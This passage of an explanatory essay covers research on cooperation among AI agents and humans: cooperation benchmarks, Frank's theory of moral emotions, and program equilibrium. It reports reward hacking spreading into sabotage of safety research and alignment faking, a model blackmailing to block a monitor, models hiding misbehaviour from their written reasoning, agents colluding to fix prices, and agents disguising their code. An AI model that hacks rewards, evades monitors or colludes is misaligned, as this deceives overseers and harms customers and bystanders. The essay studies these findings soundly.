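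In another version, a donor could spend some of its resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. This option helped Claude populations, which punished in 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent and made one another much poorer. The option to punish, which supports cooperation among people in laboratory experiments, can therefore do harm if agents use it too readily.

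The experiment met Lewontin's three conditions, but the variation was not blind. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Vallinder and Hughes treat this as a hypothesis, because they didn't test new agents against a fixed population. If it is right, Claude's generosity came partly from Anthropic's earlier training, which a population of mutating genes would lack, and selection added to it.

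The strategies are also poor evidence about motives, because the agents were following an instruction to maximise their own resources. They might have abandoned these strategies in the next game if given a different instruction.

### Changing the rules so that cooperation pays

The benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own scores. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. The models played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of contributing to a common fund, a game of trusting a partner with an investment, and a game in which two players name prices and the lower price earns more.

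When the models played a game only once, the recent ones nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Earlier studies that Tewolde and colleagues cite had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, but the new tests did not show this difference. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the four games.

This result may show only that the models followed their instructions well. Tewolde and colleagues had told each model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

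They then changed the rules. In the repeated games, another round followed with a probability of 0.8. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round but saw their new partner's recent choices. In the mediation games, the players voted for a mediator with a published plan and could let it choose for them. In the contract games, they voted for an agreement that moved points between players depending on what they did.

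A contract can remove the dilemma. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 1.5 points. Cooperating now earns 2 points rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector, so a player who cares only about points should cooperate whatever the other does.

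Repeating the game encourages cooperation through the threat of retaliation. Suppose the game lasts five rounds on average, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Players who keep cooperating each get 2 points a round, for an average total of 10. A player who defects from the start gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each remaining round, for an average total of 7.

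Tewolde and colleagues prove that such rules can sustain cooperation among fully self-interested players in any game where everyone would gain from cooperating, if another round is likely enough. The table shows how the models did in practice, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection among models |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
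| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users moving to the models that scored best. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share of the population grew when it scored above average and shrank when it scored below. In single games, this pushed out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it pushed out models that cooperated badly, and nearly all the remaining models cooperated.

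Selection for individual success can therefore favour cooperation or destroy it, depending on the rules under which agents meet. This supports Millidge's claim that competition can lead to cooperation and counts against any general rule that competition makes AI systems behave selfishly. But the simulation changed only how common each model was, and all the models came from companies that had already trained them to be useful to people.

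Reputation worked surprisingly badly, though it is on Millidge's list of conditions and matters in human cooperation. The score fell further, from 0.32 to 0.23, when players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. Cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, even though a good reputation should then have been less valuable. The models seem to have handled this information poorly, so a shared record of past behaviour may not be enough to make AI agents reward good conduct.

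Tewolde and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to check the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. Under the cooperative rules, models most often said that cooperating served their own interests or was the best response to what others would do. They almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow social norms. This is expected given their instruction, and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused a choice. Still, the result suggests that an AI society could cooperate almost perfectly with hardly any caring, a possibility Millidge described for agents that calculate well.

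Models don't reliably become more cooperative when a game has obvious moral stakes. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) put models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and common-fund games where acting morally conflicted with doing well. The models often broke the moral norm, particularly when following it reduced their payoff.

More cooperation among AI systems is also not always better for people. Hammond and colleagues list collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting meant to be competitive, as one of three main ways groups of AI systems can fail. The simulated business that fixed prices with its competitors was cooperating at its customers' expense. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to make agents that cooperate when this benefits society and refuse to collude when it doesn't. Higher scores in these games don't show whether agents can make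 this distinction, because the games include no customers or bystanders whom cooperation could harm.

### What models learn from being rewarded for cheating

Rewards for cooperation will sometimes have loopholes that a model may learn to exploit. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted, for example by making a program stop before the tests can fail it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that the damage can spread well beyond the original task. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems that allowed cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims.

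The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues added a statement to the training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other misconduct. In the earlier experiment with insecure code, explicitly asking for such code had the same effect.

Jose and Stastny, who work with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass, and included hints on how to do so. They then tested its behaviour in other situations. In one test, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

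Models that learned to cheat became worse on these tests, while models trained on a version without loopholes did not. Those that had been told cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. In another replication that Jose and Stastny cite, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from telling the models they tested that cheating was acceptable, so the remedy may not work in every case.

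A negotiating agent rewarded for bluffing could likewise become less trustworthy in general. Telling it that bluffing is part of the game, as it is in poker, might limit this. These experiments didn't involve training negotiators, but they suggest that a behaviour's effect on a model's character depends on how the model interprets it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change what reward hacking meant to the model before it started the programming problems. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. This seemed to work, since the model described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view in debates, and approved of its own attempts to cheat.

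After it learned to cheat, however, it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents. Its four runs had combined scores between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents or inoculation. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of all four scoring above all five would have been 1 in 126. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it as intended.

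The same method worked when there was no existing association to overcome. Jose and Stastny wrote other documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models trained on them adopted those positions once they learned to cheat. In both cases the model had appeared to accept what it read, so its stated beliefs didn't show how later training would change it. A developer could be misled in the same way by a model that says it values cooperation, even if it sounds sincere under hard questioning.

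## Moral emotions as commitments when minds are partly readable

Anyone can say they value cooperation, so people have trouble telling who really does, just as developers do with models. In the late 1980s the economist Robert Frank proposed that moral emotions help people overcome this problem. Guilt makes people keep promises they would gain by breaking. It also shows in the face and voice, so others can sometimes tell who feels it and decide to trust them.

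If Frank is right, people care about keeping promises for its own sake because those who did so once fared better than those who kept promises only when it benefited them. Millidge's explanation for such caring depends on how hard it is to calculate the consequences of each act, but Frank's also applies to someone who could calculate them perfectly. Others would not rely on this person's promise if they knew the person would break it as soon as that became advantageous.

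### Promises that nobody has reason to believe

The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in a story that Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but only if she promises not to give evidence against him. She is happy to promise, but they both know that once she is free she will have no reason to keep her word. The kidnapper therefore can't safely release her, although they would both prefer it.

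The victim needs a *commitment device*, something that binds her to a course of action she will later be tempted to abandon. No court would enforce a contract with her kidnapper, but if he could see that she would be too ashamed to break a promise, he could let her go. Her conscience would help her, even though it would later stop her from going to the police.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage when other people are deciding whom to trust. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had already written about feelings that back up both promises and threats in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1984).

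Guilt gives people a reason to keep their promises. Suppose an investor can give ten coins to a partner, whose business will turn them into thirty. The partner can then return fifteen or keep everything. A partner who cares only about money will keep all thirty, so an investor who knows this won't invest, and the partner gets nothing. Now suppose the guilt of keeping everything would feel as bad to the partner as losing twenty coins. This partner prefers to return fifteen, so an investor who knows this will invest, and both end up with fifteen.

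The partner who feels guilt benefits only because the investor can recognise the guilt. If the investor can't tell the two kinds of partner apart, both kinds are equally likely to receive an investment. The one without guilt then makes thirty coins from it and the other makes fifteen.

Anger can make threats credible in a similar way. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, anger can drive people to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Suppose one person proposes how to divide ten coins, and the other can accept the split or leave them both with nothing. A responder who cares only about coins will accept one, but if the proposer knows that the responder would angrily refuse fewer than four, the proposer will offer four.

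Anger in this example moves three coins from one person to the other and creates no new wealth. The advantage of commitment can therefore favour a vengeful or greedy disposition as well as a kind one.

### Cooperators, mimics and the cost of checking

If honest people could always recognise one another at no cost, cheats could deal only with other cheats. They would earn little and eventually disappear. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a summary of Frank's argument on the website Living Economics, starts from the fact that both kinds of people still exist.

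In Frank's model, people meet for a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their posture, breathing and facial expressions partly reveal whether they are honest, but Koliofotis (2021) notes in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* that cooperators have to give up some of their payoff to recognise one another. This leaves room for mimics, who look honest enough to fool anyone who doesn't check.

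A simplified version with the payoffs used earlier shows how cooperators and mimics can coexist. Suppose that checking lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.75 and always lets them find another cooperator. A cooperator who checks gets 3 − 0.75, or 2.25. One who doesn't check meets someone at random and gets 3*x* on average, where *x* is the fraction of people who cooperate. Checking therefore gives a higher payoff only when less than three quarters of the population cooperates.

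When cooperators make up more than three quarters of the population, they stop checking. Mimics then earn more than cooperators and become more common. Below three quarters, cooperators check and deal with one another, while mimics can deal only with other mimics and earn only 1. Cooperators then become more common again, so the population stays around three quarters cooperators. If checking reduced a cooperator's payoff by only 0.3, this balance would be at nine tenths.

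In this model, honest people never eliminate cheats, because checking stops being worthwhile once cheats are rare enough. But cheats can't take over either, as long as checking works.

### How reliable detection has to be

Detection does not have to be perfect to keep cheats out. Suppose nearly everyone cooperates except with partners they recognise as defectors, and they recognise a defector with probability *p*. A rare defector gets 1 when a partner recognises them and 5 when a partner doesn't, so they earn an average of

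1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

Cooperators earn 3 with one another, so they do better than the defector when the detection rate *p* is greater than one half. At 40 per cent the defector earns 3.4 and cheating spreads, while at 60 per cent the defector earns 2.6 and cheating dies out. The same threshold applies to the chance of another round in a repeated game.

The required detection rate rises with the temptation to cheat. It equals the extra gain from cheating a cooperator divided by what the cheat loses if recognised, which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If cheating a cooperator paid 9 instead of 5, cooperators would have to recognise defectors more than three quarters of the time. So people who can judge whom to trust with a small loan may not be good enough judges to trust anyone with their life savings.

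Cooperators can also harm one another by being too suspicious. If each mistakes a fellow cooperator for a defector one time in five, and defects in response, each earns an average of 2.76 when they meet instead of 3. Cooperators then need to recognise more than 56 per cent of real defectors to do better than a rare defector.

### Whether a cheat could keep the honest face

A cheat who showed all the signs of guilt without feeling any would undermine the theory. Biologists know this problem from the *green beard*, a thought experiment that William Hamilton proposed and Richard Dawkins named. In it, a gene gives its bearers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and also makes them help anyone else with the mark. A mutant that kept the beard but stopped helping would still receive help, so its descendants would replace the helpers.

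Koliofotis acknowledges that Frank's 1987 model has no defence against mutant defectors who look just like cooperators. The model includes cooperators who look honest and defectors who look dishonest, but it leaves out these mimics. Adding them would drive cooperation to extinction.

Koliofotis finds a better answer in Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. Frank describes a cooperator as someone with an inherited capacity for moral feeling, perhaps strengthened by upbringing. The feeling causes both the helpful behaviour and the visible signs. A mutation that stops someone from helping by weakening their sympathy also weakens their facial expression of it, so other people can see the difference. Koliofotis calls this a "red-beard" explanation.

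Frank also suggests how moral emotions could have become linked to outward signs. The emotions may first have helped people control their impulses, by making them give up a small gain now for a larger one later. The emotions also happened to produce these signs, which other people gradually learned to read. Natural selection could then have refined the signs for communication. A chance mutation would be unlikely to produce the signs in someone without the emotions, because the signs involve the face, voice, posture and eyes together.

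The philosophers Heath and Rioux object that a mimic is more likely to start as a cooperator, who already has the signs and only has to lose the tendency to cooperate. Koliofotis replies that a mutation can't remove this tendency without changing the emotion that also produces the signs.

This reply works only if a feeling reliably leads to the action. People can feel sorry for someone, look sorry, and still keep the money. A mutation that made them give less weight to sympathy in their decisions might leave their faces unchanged. Koliofotis considers the similar possibility that separate brain mechanisms produce the behaviour and the expression, and answers that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the two would probably share parts. Shared parts would make it harder, but not impossible, for selection to separate the expression from the behaviour.

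### When preferences themselves evolve

Frank's idea led economists to study the evolution of preferences more generally. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes the usual method, the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In this approach, people act on their preferences, and the material payoffs of their actions determine how many descendants or imitators they have. Economists then study whether people who want something other than their own material success will last.

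The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that the answer depends heavily on whether people can see one another's preferences. They assumed that people meet at random and called an outcome stable if a few newcomers with different preferences can't do better than everyone else.

When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, only *efficient* outcomes (those with the highest total payoff) are stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is mutual cooperation, for a total of 6. Mutual defection can't last because a few newcomers who like to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate in return can do better than the existing population. They see that its members won't cooperate, so they defect against them and earn 1, like everyone else. But they recognise one another and cooperate, earning 3 each, so they spread. Once they are common, they can also recognise a selfish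 newcomer and refuse to cooperate.

When preferences are completely hidden, a stable outcome must be a *Nash equilibrium* of the material payoffs, a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such pair is mutual defection. A population of sincere cooperators would be defenceless against a selfish newcomer, who would earn 5 from each of them without being noticed.

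At intermediate rates of recognition, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose that people recognise one another's preferences in 30 per cent of meetings. A rare defector among cooperators earns an average of 3.8, so defection spreads. But in a population of defectors, a few conditional cooperators, who cooperate only when they recognise one another, earn an average of 1.6 when they meet each other. They earn 1 against everyone else, as the defectors do, so they have a slight advantage and cooperation begins to spread.

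Partial readability is not always enough to sustain sincere cooperation. It can help cooperators get started but leave them too poor at detecting cheats to remain common. In this game, cooperators would keep cheats out if their chance of detecting one were above one half.

### Moral preferences that nobody can see

Cooperation can survive without mind-reading if people often meet others like themselves. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, point out that this is common, because people tend to deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their culture or religion. They measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*, σ, which is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when each type meets only its own type.

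With the usual payoffs, a rare defector meets another defector with probability σ and earns an average of

1σ + 5(1 − σ).

This is the earlier formula with σ in place of the detection rate *p*. If σ is 0.6, defectors earn 2.6 and cooperators earn 3. Nobody can recognise a defector, but defectors still do worse because they so often meet one another.

Alger and Weibull ask which preferences would evolve under these conditions. In their model, a person with a *degree of morality* κ gives a weight of 1 − κ to their own payoff and a weight of κ to the payoff they would get if their partner acted in the same way. Against a cooperating partner, such a person values cooperation at 3 and defection at

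5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ,

and therefore cooperates when κ is greater than one half. Alger and Weibull prove that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity. Pure selfishness is stable when people meet at random, but loses its advantage as soon as they meet their own type more often than chance, in any game where each person's payoff depends on what the other does.

The preference that evolves in this model differs somewhat from kindness, because someone who asks what would happen if everyone acted as they do may behave well without caring how their partner feels. Alger and Weibull compare the moral part of the preference to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

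Alger and Weibull take the pattern of who meets whom as given, but people also choose their friends and business partners. Wang and Wu include this choice in their model and find that purely generous people can lose out because they accept bad bargains. When people can see each other's types, one successful type insists on the highest joint payoff and then tries to get as much of it as possible for itself.

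That type can fail when preferences are hidden, because its members can't be sure that a promising new partner is what they seem. A *parochial* type still succeeds. Its members get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind, with whom they try to achieve the highest joint payoff. By their own standards, they lose nothing by leaving a partner of another type, so they keep looking until they find one another. Their cooperation is sincere but doesn't extend to outsiders. Hendrycks worries that AI systems would similarly cooperate among themselves and not with people.

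### When deception evolves too

The detection rate in these models is fixed, but natural selection can also improve people's ability to deceive one another. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let preferences and cleverness evolve together. Cleverness itself lowers fitness, but it gives a person some chance of deceiving a less clever one about their own preferences and intentions. When deception fails, or when two people are equally clever, they see each other's preferences perfectly.

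Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, however easy deception becomes. This surprising result depends on equally clever people being able to see one another's preferences. If the cleverest type is defecting against its own members, newcomers who are just as clever can recognize one another, cooperate and do better. Without this ability, the cleverest type could get stuck in mutual defection.

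Whether the efficient outcome is actually stable depends on the cost of deceiving people. Suppose that becoming clever enough to deceive an ordinary cooperator costs *k* and works with probability *q*. A successful deceiver gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If they do as well as everyone else when deception fails, they gain 2*q* on average, which is not worth the cost as long as

*k*/*q* > 2.

If attempting deception lowers the deceiver's payoff by 0.5, a deceiver who succeeds one time in five gains 0.4 on average before that loss and does worse than an honest person, while one who succeeds two times in five gains 0.8 and does better. In the second case mutual cooperation is unstable, and so is every other outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

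Sincere cooperation could therefore have lasted among our ancestors even if some could deceive others, provided that deception was difficult enough. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, add that this difficulty might not last. If honest signs are merely harder for defectors to produce, selection will favour any mutation that makes them easier to fake. They also mention a more hopeful possibility, in which deceivers get better at deceiving while their targets get better at detecting them, leaving cooperation common and exploitation rare.

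### Whether people can recognise defectors

In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested his theory. They put 99 students who didn't know one another into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money, and could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each predicted what the other two would do, and their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

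Brosig in 2002 and Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt in 2012 reported similar results. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay then combined these experiments with three of their own in *We can see inside* (2016). Altogether, 702 people made 1,368 predictions. The last column of the table shows how often cooperators would have to recognise a rare defector to make cheating unprofitable, calculated by applying the earlier formula to the money at stake in each experiment.

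| Experiment | Participants | Predictions | Minutes of conversation | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 198 | 30 | 50% |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 | 50% |
| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt | 158 | 158 | 10 | 50% |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 | 50% |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 | 70% |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 | 70% |

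The first of the three new studies found no sign that people could predict better than chance, but the six experiments together confirmed that they can. Some participants in the new studies probably knew one another already, and players in the third study learned what their partners had chosen, so a few may have been protecting their reputations.

Frank's theory requires much more than predicting better than chance. Suppose that 70 of 100 people cooperate, and a judge labels 20 of the 100 as defectors and is right about 10 of them. The judge is right about 70 people overall, while labelling 20 people at random would be right about 62 on average. But the judge has recognised only 10 of the 30 defectors. With the usual payoffs, a rare defector whom cooperators recognised one time in three would earn about 3.7, more than a cooperator would, so cheating would spread.

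In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments (*Altruists with Green Beards*, 2005), people predicted one another's choices better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators. Fehr and Fischbacher argue that choices are predictable because many people cooperate if they expect their partner to. Two players who have reassured each other may then correctly predict that both will cooperate, even if neither is a good judge of character.

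Frank defended his theory in the same issue of the journal. *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005) restates his earlier standard that economists should assume people care about more than themselves only if they can plausibly show that these concerns don't stop people from acquiring resources in competition with others. By this standard, selfish players' higher earnings count against the theory, unless people are better at recognising or avoiding defectors outside the laboratory.

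Manson and colleagues got a more negative result when participants didn't know they were about to play. They put 105 students into 35 groups of three same-sex strangers, who talked for ten minutes. Each student then played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two and guessed what each had chosen. Although 66 per cent of the choices were cooperative, the students did no better than chance at guessing who had cooperated.

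Another 105 students watched videos of the conversations. Those who knew about the game while watching did no better than chance either. The 70 who didn't know came closest to beating chance, but their accuracy was significant only when they judged people of the opposite sex. An earlier experiment by DeSteno and colleagues had linked crossing arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands to selfish choices, but these movements didn't predict defection here.

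It matters whether participants know about the game in advance. Manson and colleagues argue that when people can make promises about their choices, the experiment tests whether others can recognise a lie rather than an untrustworthy person. Sparks and colleagues reply in effect that an announced game is closer to the situation that matters, because people often negotiate before they cooperate, which gives a would-be cheat a reason to look honest. Sparks and colleagues analysed only announced games, so their findings don't contradict the result of Manson and colleagues.

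At most, these experiments show that people have a modest ability to predict what a stranger will do after discussing it with them. Our ancestors usually had much more evidence, such as years of acquaintance and gossip. But long acquaintance also brings repeated dealings and reputation, which can explain why cooperation is advantageous without Frank's theory.

### Dispositions that are hard to fake and hard to change

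To work as a commitment, a moral emotion must be hard to fake, and the person who has it must also be unable to switch it off when it becomes inconvenient. The partner in the earlier example might feel and show real guilt at the thought of keeping the investor's money, but get rid of the feeling after receiving the ten coins. The investor would then lose everything despite having read the partner's mind correctly.

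Suppose the partner's disposition changes in this way with probability *c*. The investor can expect to get back 15(1 − *c*) coins, so handing over ten is worthwhile only if *c* is less than one third. People can harden themselves or find excuses, but they usually can't make themselves stop feeling guilty within an afternoon, so a sincere expression of guilt is useful evidence about what they will do later.

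AI training doesn't automatically connect what a system shows with what it will do. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, for example, models learned to keep misbehaviour out of their written reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Training had acted on the visible sign separately from the behaviour, which Koliofotis thinks human biology makes difficult for natural selection to do. Machines can also produce such signs easily. DeSteno and colleagues had a humanoid robot make the gestures they had linked to selfishness, and people expected it to give them less, though an operator was controlling its movements.

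A model's fixed weights could in principle make its dispositions steadier than a person's, but after a partner has examined the model, its owner can give it new instructions, retrain it or replace it. Even programs that can read each other's code need a way to verify that the code they read is the code that will run.

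## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

Frank's cooperators have to judge a partner's feelings from their face, but a computer program can read its partner's entire code before choosing a move. If two players in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's, they can cooperate even if they care only about their own points.

### A program that cooperates only with copies of itself

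Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from an observation by the mathematician John von Neumann: a program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program to a computer that runs both. Tennenholtz considers a program with the following rule:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so neither player gains by changing their program alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a *program equilibrium*. Defecting is better in the ordinary game because it doesn't affect what the partner does, but here a player who switches to a different program causes their partner's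 program to defect.

Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure against a hostile partner, which is 1 in this game. Some of these outcomes are very unfair. For example, two matching programs could have the first player defect 60 per cent of the time while the second always cooperates, for averages of 4.2 and 1.2. The second player can't do better by switching programs, because the first player's program would then always defect, leaving the second with at most 1.

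Exact matching solves the green-beard problem because the mark is the whole program, so a cheat that copies it also copies its cooperation. But even harmless differences break the match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one of two identical programs. Comments have no effect when a program runs, but the two would no longer match, so both would defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of programs that require exact matches to a war between incompatible cliques.

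### Predicting what a partner will do

A program could instead run its partner's program and copy the result. But if the partner does the same, each program runs the other without end. Glass credits Caspar Oesterheld with a solution in which a program cooperates outright some of the time, for example 5 per cent, and otherwise runs its partner and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average, until one program cooperates outright and every program before it in the chain copies this. A program that always defected would average only 1.2 against such a partner.

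Programs that simulate their partners treat any two partners the same if they act the same, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Adding a comment to a partner's code therefore doesn't change how such a program treats it.

Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proofs instead. Their simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its partner will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no partner can exploit FairBot.

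The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they cooperate. Let *P* be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.

The first part follows from FairBot's code. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, if a proof of cooperation exists, FairBot's condition is met and it cooperates. The system can therefore prove *P*, and both FairBots find the proof.

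Löb's theorem seems counterintuitive, but its proof is short. The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *S* has a proof, then *P* is true."

1. Suppose that *S* has a proof. The system can then prove *S*, and can also prove that *S* has a proof. Together these give a proof of *P*.
2. We already know that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true.
3. So if *S* has a proof, *P* is true. This is *S* itself, and we have just proved it.
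4. Since *S* has a proof, *P* is true.

The same argument doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and defects only when it finds none. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A real program would have to limit its search, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would score more points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table shows how many points the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

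| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well against each of these four partners as any other program in the table. But no program, including PrudentBot, is best against every possible partner, because someone could always write a partner that punishes that program in particular.

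### Cooperation without caring

Someone who cared only about points would choose PrudentBot from this table, and it would cooperate reliably with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. If AI systems could read each other this well, competition could therefore favour reliable cooperation without favouring any concern for others.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with a joking comparison to the common cold. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost never does, so in a sense it cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to return the favour by infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues add that if we cared about viruses as much as about our friends, the payoffs would change and the situation would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. PrudentBot cooperates in a real Prisoner's Dilemma, without caring about the other player.

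This result and that of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya both predict mutual cooperation, but they differ about the motive behind it. In the Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya model, people who like to cooperate spread when everyone can see everyone else's preferences. People in that model always act on their preferences, so only a different preference can commit them to cooperating, whereas a line of code can commit a program. In the earlier example of the investor, the partner returned fifteen coins out of guilt. An investor could rely just as well on a program with a fixed instruction to return fifteen, and an owner who cared only about money would be glad to install it.

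However, an agent with selfish aims can cooperate reliably only if it follows its rule even when breaking it would serve those aims better.

Transparency wouldn't do much to eliminate caring, either. An agent that cared about its partners but refused to let them exploit it would do as well as PrudentBot against every partner in the table except the unconditional cooperator, with whom it would cooperate for 3 points instead of defecting for 5. If one partner in a hundred cooperated unconditionally, the caring agent would score an average of 0.02 points less per game. With a disadvantage this small, whether AI systems cared might depend more on how developers trained them than on competition between them.

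### When nobody can see a commitment

At the other extreme, if players can't see anything about each other before they choose, neither a person with a conscience nor a program with a binding instruction can show a partner that it will cooperate.

Cooperation then depends on further rounds or on someone who enforces agreements, unless similar agents tend to meet each other, as in Alger and Weibull's model. Copies of one AI model that mostly dealt with each other might meet this condition. Repetition and enforcement also work on selfish agents, so they do little to make selection favour caring.

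Frank's explanation therefore works best between the two extremes, where people can see signs of one another's dispositions but can't read or write binding instructions. Guilt is useful to people partly because they can't show each other source code that commits them to cooperating.

### Tournaments between programs

Reading a program is much easier than predicting what it will do. In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong entered programs in a tournament where each could read its opponent's code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included an example program that cooperated only with programs that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, so it and the example program would defect against each other, even though each has a sensible rule for when to cooperate.

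The tournament described in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* had 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Luck mattered a lot, since three programs that simply cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26.

One reader ran the tournament another 100 times, and the original winner fell to third place. The new leader cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else, after waiting nine seconds so that programs trying to simulate it might run out of time. Another reader thought that most entrants found the problem too hard and submitted something simple, while the few who tried harder prepared mainly to face one another.

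Language models are better at this kind of analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they had also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless strings. However, nobody had written these strategies to fool a reader.

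Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. The agents ran on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds and could rewrite their programs between matches. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponent where this helped.

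One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move while making its code look like a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". But overall, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

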